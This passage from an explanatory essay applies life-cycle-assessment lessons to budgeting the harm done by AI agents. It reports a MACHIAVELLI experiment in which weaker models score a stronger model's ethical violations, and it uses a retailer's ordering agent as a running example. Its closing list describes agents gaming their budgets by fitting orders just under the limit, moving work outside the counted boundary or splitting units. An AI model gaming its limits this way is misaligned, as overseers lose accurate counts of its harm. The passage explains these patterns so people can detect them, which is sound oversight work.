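The paper tests the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played one of the games ten times, for 100 steps each. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored Sonnet's options for a different ethical concern, such as honesty or fairness. The loss was the number of violations beyond those in the least harmful option available, so violations the agent couldn't avoid added nothing to it.

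| Setting | Violations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least harmful option | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, violations fell by about two-fifths with no visible loss of reward. The 5% target reduced the reward by about a quarter, and the agent did not reach it in 100 steps. The results are encouraging, but the same model played the game and, in separate calls, detected the violations. Any kind of violation it tends to overlook would be missing from both the feedback and the results.

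The method depends on accurate measurement of the losses. Random errors that average out to zero and delays of a few steps do little damage in the long run. Undercounting is worse because it doesn't average out. If the retailer notices only half of the agent's wrong orders, the method could hold the measured rate to 10% while the true rate is 20%. At least one of the scoring programs also has to give a harmful action a different score from the safe default. Otherwise the penalty is zero, and no weight on it can discourage the harmful action.

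The guarantee covers only the average loss. With the settings above, 100 clean steps in a row lower the weight by 1, which could remove the penalty just before a rare and very large mistake. The paper says the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommends monitoring individual actions for those. The retailer could use the method for wrong product codes, because these errors are small, fairly common and easy to find on a spot check, but the limit on crates should remain a cap. At the retailer's standard of 1 wrong code in 100, the term 11/*T* takes 1,100 steps to fall to the target, which is nearly four weeks at 300 records a week.

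### One product, several answers

Both a cap and an adjustable weight need a repeatable count. *Uncertainty in LCA* (Scrucca, Baldassarri et al., 2020) compares life-cycle assessments by six practitioners of the same bottle of red wine from an Italian winery. Working separately from the same inventory data, the practitioners took different approaches and got clearly different results. After they agreed on the system boundary and the processes to include, their results became comparable for all six kinds of environmental harm. Some variation remained because they chose different datasets to describe the same process.

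The spread was much wider in *Comparison of the environmental assessment of an identical office building* (Frischknecht, Birgisdottir and colleagues, 2019), in which 22 institutions applied the methods of many countries to one building in Austria. They all used the same quantities of materials and the same electricity demand, but their totals ranged from 10 to 71 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per square metre per year. For making the materials alone, the results differed by a factor of 2.6.

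The totals differ partly because countries differ and partly because the assessments used different methods. Frischknecht and colleagues see no cause for concern, because they think the totals mainly reflect real differences between countries. For example, the highest figure for emissions from electricity was 30 times the lowest. But the Danish assessment, which had the lowest total, assumed a future grid that runs entirely on renewable energy. It also spread the emissions from construction over 80 years, while most of the others used 50. Switching from 80 years to 50 raises the yearly share of the original construction by 60% for the same building. Only 13 of the approaches included transport to the site and construction work.

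Databases are another source of disagreement. *The Influence of Database Selection on Environmental Impact Results* (2020) reports on six kinds of packaging, each modelled in three databases. The databases gave similar results for climate but often differed on other kinds of harm. For aluminium cans, one tool multiplied water use by a world-average factor of 42.85, although the factor for Norway, a major source of Europe's aluminium, is 0.634. The same tool had no factor for antimony, a metal used to make plastic bottles, so any antimony counted as zero. An impact budget has the same problem if it scores unlisted actions as zero.

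Databases of different types also agree less often on climate results. In *How do carbon footprints from LCA and EEIOA databases compare?*, Steubing, de Koning and colleagues (2022) matched products in ecoinvent, which describes individual processes, with products in EXIOBASE, which describes whole industries. For more than half of the matched products, the carbon footprints in the two databases differed by more than a factor of two.

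A limit is therefore valid only for the counting method used to set it. Tozan (2022) describes a 2021 Danish strategy that limits large new buildings to 12 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per square metre per year. The Austrian office would meet this limit on the 2019 Danish figure of 10 kg, but the highest of the national figures is almost six times the limit. Frischknecht and colleagues insist that a country's benchmarks should use the same methods and databases as its assessments. Likewise, if the retailer worked out its 20-crate limit using four-week tests and then switched to one-night tests, it would need a new limit, even though the storeroom was the same size.

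### Category rules and outside reviewers

Category rules are meant to settle these choices for a whole type of product. *Comparison of type III environmental product declarations for construction products* (Gelowitz and McArthur, 2017) checked how well they work for insulation, flooring and cladding, using 50 externally verified environmental declarations and the 13 category rules behind them. It found that 38% of the declarations lacked information that the ISO standard requires and 8% contained contradictions. Comparability ranged from 1% to 24% within a product category and from 8% to 83% among declarations that followed the same rule.

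A shared rule can clearly help, but much less if it is vague. With 13 rules for three kinds of product, manufacturers can also look for a favourable one. Gelowitz and McArthur blame much of the poor quality on the lack of regulation of rule-writing, and add that the organisations that write the rules are also responsible for verification.

AI training still has no category rule, and Bashir and colleagues warn that accounting choices can change the reported emissions per request tenfold. Until a rule exists, they want companies to list everything they leave out and estimate its size. Such a list would also be useful for agents, because the owner could use the estimates to set the margin.

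LCA also relies on critical review, in which experts check a study against the standards. ISO's *Environmental management — Life cycle assessment — Critical review processes and reviewer competencies* (2024) explains that a review is compulsory for any study that supports a public claim that one product is better than another. Reviewers don't need accreditation, but ISO makes each of them personally responsible for the work and tells them to put content before form. RISE, a Swedish research institute, notes that the panel for a public comparison includes representatives of competing products. This is clever because competitors have good reason to look for burdens that the study left out.

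Reviewers can work alongside the assessors or wait for the finished study. In *Critical review*, Inaba (2026) stresses the advantages of reviewing during the study, which reduces the need for later revisions. Inaba adds that reviewers examine the methods, data, interpretation and reporting, but don't validate the study's goal or how people use the results. A reviewer could approve a consistent count of tokens even if the retailer was using it to prevent wrong orders, which the count doesn't measure.

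An agent's budget needs to be reviewed before the first live run, because a review after the job is finished can't stop an order. The retailer has no competitor to put on the panel, but it could ask the warehouse manager to look for orders that the count would miss, since the manager has to find space for any surplus.

The retailer could also repeat the wine experiment on a small scale. Two accountants would independently count the unwanted crates in the same ten logged runs. They would then discuss every difference, add their decisions to the rule, and try again with ten new runs. If their counts still differed by up to 10%, the retailer could lower its limit from 20 crates to 18.

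### A one-page rule for the retailer

The retailer's own category rule could fit on a page. It applies to every agent that reconciles supplier records, whichever model the agent uses.

| Item | Resource budget | Impact budget |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide when to stop the agent and which department pays | To decide whether the agent may send an order or edit a record |
| Unit | One weekly reconciliation of all 300 suppliers, including failed runs | One supplier's deliveries over one week |
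| Limit | 2 million tokens, $40 and two hours, with a ceiling of 10 million tokens and $200 a month | 20 crates beyond what the task requires, with a ceiling of 500 a week across all suppliers |
| Boundary | Every call by the agent and its sub-agents, and any training they start. Leaves out the work that outside services do to answer a call | Every order and edit by the agent and its sub-agents, and the results over at least four weeks on copied records. Leaves out suppliers' reactions |
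| Baseline | Zero | Average sales over the past eight weeks, or a quantity that the purchasing manager approves before the run |
| Allocation | Sub-agents' use counts towards the agent's total. Agents that share a summary split its tokens equally | None when deciding whether to stop an action, so all the crates count. Shapley shares afterwards, to decide which agent to repair first |
| Cut-off | None | None, so parts of a crate add up. Any unlisted action needs the purchasing manager's approval |
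| Margin | The gateway reserves the most that each call could cost | The limit is half of the 40 crates that the storeroom can hold |
| Log | Every call, receipt and uncertain charge | Every proposed action, test result and approval, with the version of the copied records |

Suppose the shop sells an average of 40 crates of soap a week. The agent orders 52, then finds another invoice and tries to order 10 more. The first order counts as 12 unwanted crates and goes through. The second would bring the total to 22, so the gateway holds it. Any two accountants with the log should agree on both numbers.

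They might disagree if the supplier added two free crates to the delivery, because the rule doesn't mention gifts. The purchasing manager should decide whether free crates count, add the answer to the rule, and apply it only to later runs. The retailer should also repeat its trial runs whenever it changes the agent's model, since the new model may need more tokens or make different mistakes.

### Signs that an account is failing

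A rule that worked in trials can stop working once an agent has to stay within it. Some warning signs are visible in the log, and others appear when the retailer compares the log with what arrives at the warehouse:

- The total drops when the agent starts buying in work, although the same work still gets done. Some of it has probably moved outside the boundary.
- Many totals lie just under the limit. A series of orders with 19 surplus crates each suggests that the agent is fitting its orders to the rule.
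- Extending the test from four weeks to five changes the count a lot, so the count hasn't converged.
- The surplus in the warehouse grows while the counted surplus stays the same. The count has become less complete, and the margin is now too small.
- Later corrections nearly always raise the total. Random errors would lower it about as often.
- Exceptions and written-off charges grow faster than the amount of work.
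- The agent gets through more work whenever the unit changes, for example when one reconciliation becomes several smaller ones with a full budget each.
- The count of unwanted crates is zero week after week.

A long run of zeros could mean the agent is careful or the count is broken. The retailer can find out by submitting an order for 400 crates on a test copy and checking whether the gateway stops it.
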